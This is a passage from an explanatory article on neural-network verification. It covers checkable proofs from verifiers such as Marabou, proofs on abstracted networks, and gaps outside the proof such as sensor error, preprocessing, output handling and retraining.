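Users have to trust all of a verifier's code, unless the verifier also writes out a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the claim y ≤ 2.5, such a proof could list the three cases from the earlier branch-and-bound example and the inequalities that prove the claim in each. When both neurons are on, for instance, y = 2·x1, and doubling x1 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole square and that the arithmetic is right. A bug in the verifier's search could still make it miss a proof, but the checker would reject an invalid one.

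Marabou can produce proofs of this kind as a tree with a branch for every split. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) explain why this slows it down in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. The tree can have a huge number of branches, so the proof may take a lot of memory. The verifier also has to turn off any shortcut that its proof format can't express.

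Elboher and colleagues propose proving the property on a smaller network, which CORA would produce by merging neurons. The full proof would combine a proof that the smaller network satisfies the property with a proof that its output ranges always contain the original network's outputs. To save time, a fast verifier that doesn't produce proofs would first test whether the smaller network is good enough. The researchers expect shorter proofs but leave the measurements to future work.

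A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but it doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network unless the proof rules do. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Until then, a second verifier offers some protection if its code was written independently. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug because they shared a library.

### What happens before and after the network

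Even a checked proof that accounts for rounding covers only the computation between the network's inputs and its outputs. If a distance sensor can be wrong by 50 feet, a proof for distances above 1,000 feet guarantees nothing about an aircraft whose true distance is 1,020 feet, because the network may receive 970. The engineer can widen the input class by 50 feet, but that error limit has to come from tests of the sensor.

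Other software usually resizes images or rescales measurements before the network receives them. If that software supplies metres to a network trained on feet, the numbers may still fall inside the verified range, in which case the proof holds but the network's output is wrong. Engineers can add simple steps such as rescaling to the network as extra layers, so that the proof covers them too.

The code that uses the network's output matters just as much. The collision-avoidance networks give the best advisory the lowest score, whereas most classifiers give the best label the highest. A program that picked the highest score would issue the worst advisory every time, even though every proof about the scores would still be valid. Manino and colleagues cite accidents in conventional systems caused by errors in converting numbers from one type to another. One such error destroyed a $370 million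 rocket, and another made an air-defence missile fail, with fatal results.

Finally, a proof applies to one set of weights. If retraining changed the output weight of h1 in the example from 1 to 1.3, y would reach 2.6 at the corner (1, 1), and the claim y ≤ 2.5 would be false. A developer can run the verifier again after each update or prove the claim for a range of weights in advance. If both output weights stay between 0.8 and 1.2, y cannot exceed 2.4. NNV can analyse ranges of weights, but larger ranges give looser bounds, and a full retraining would probably move the weights outside any range narrow enough to verify.
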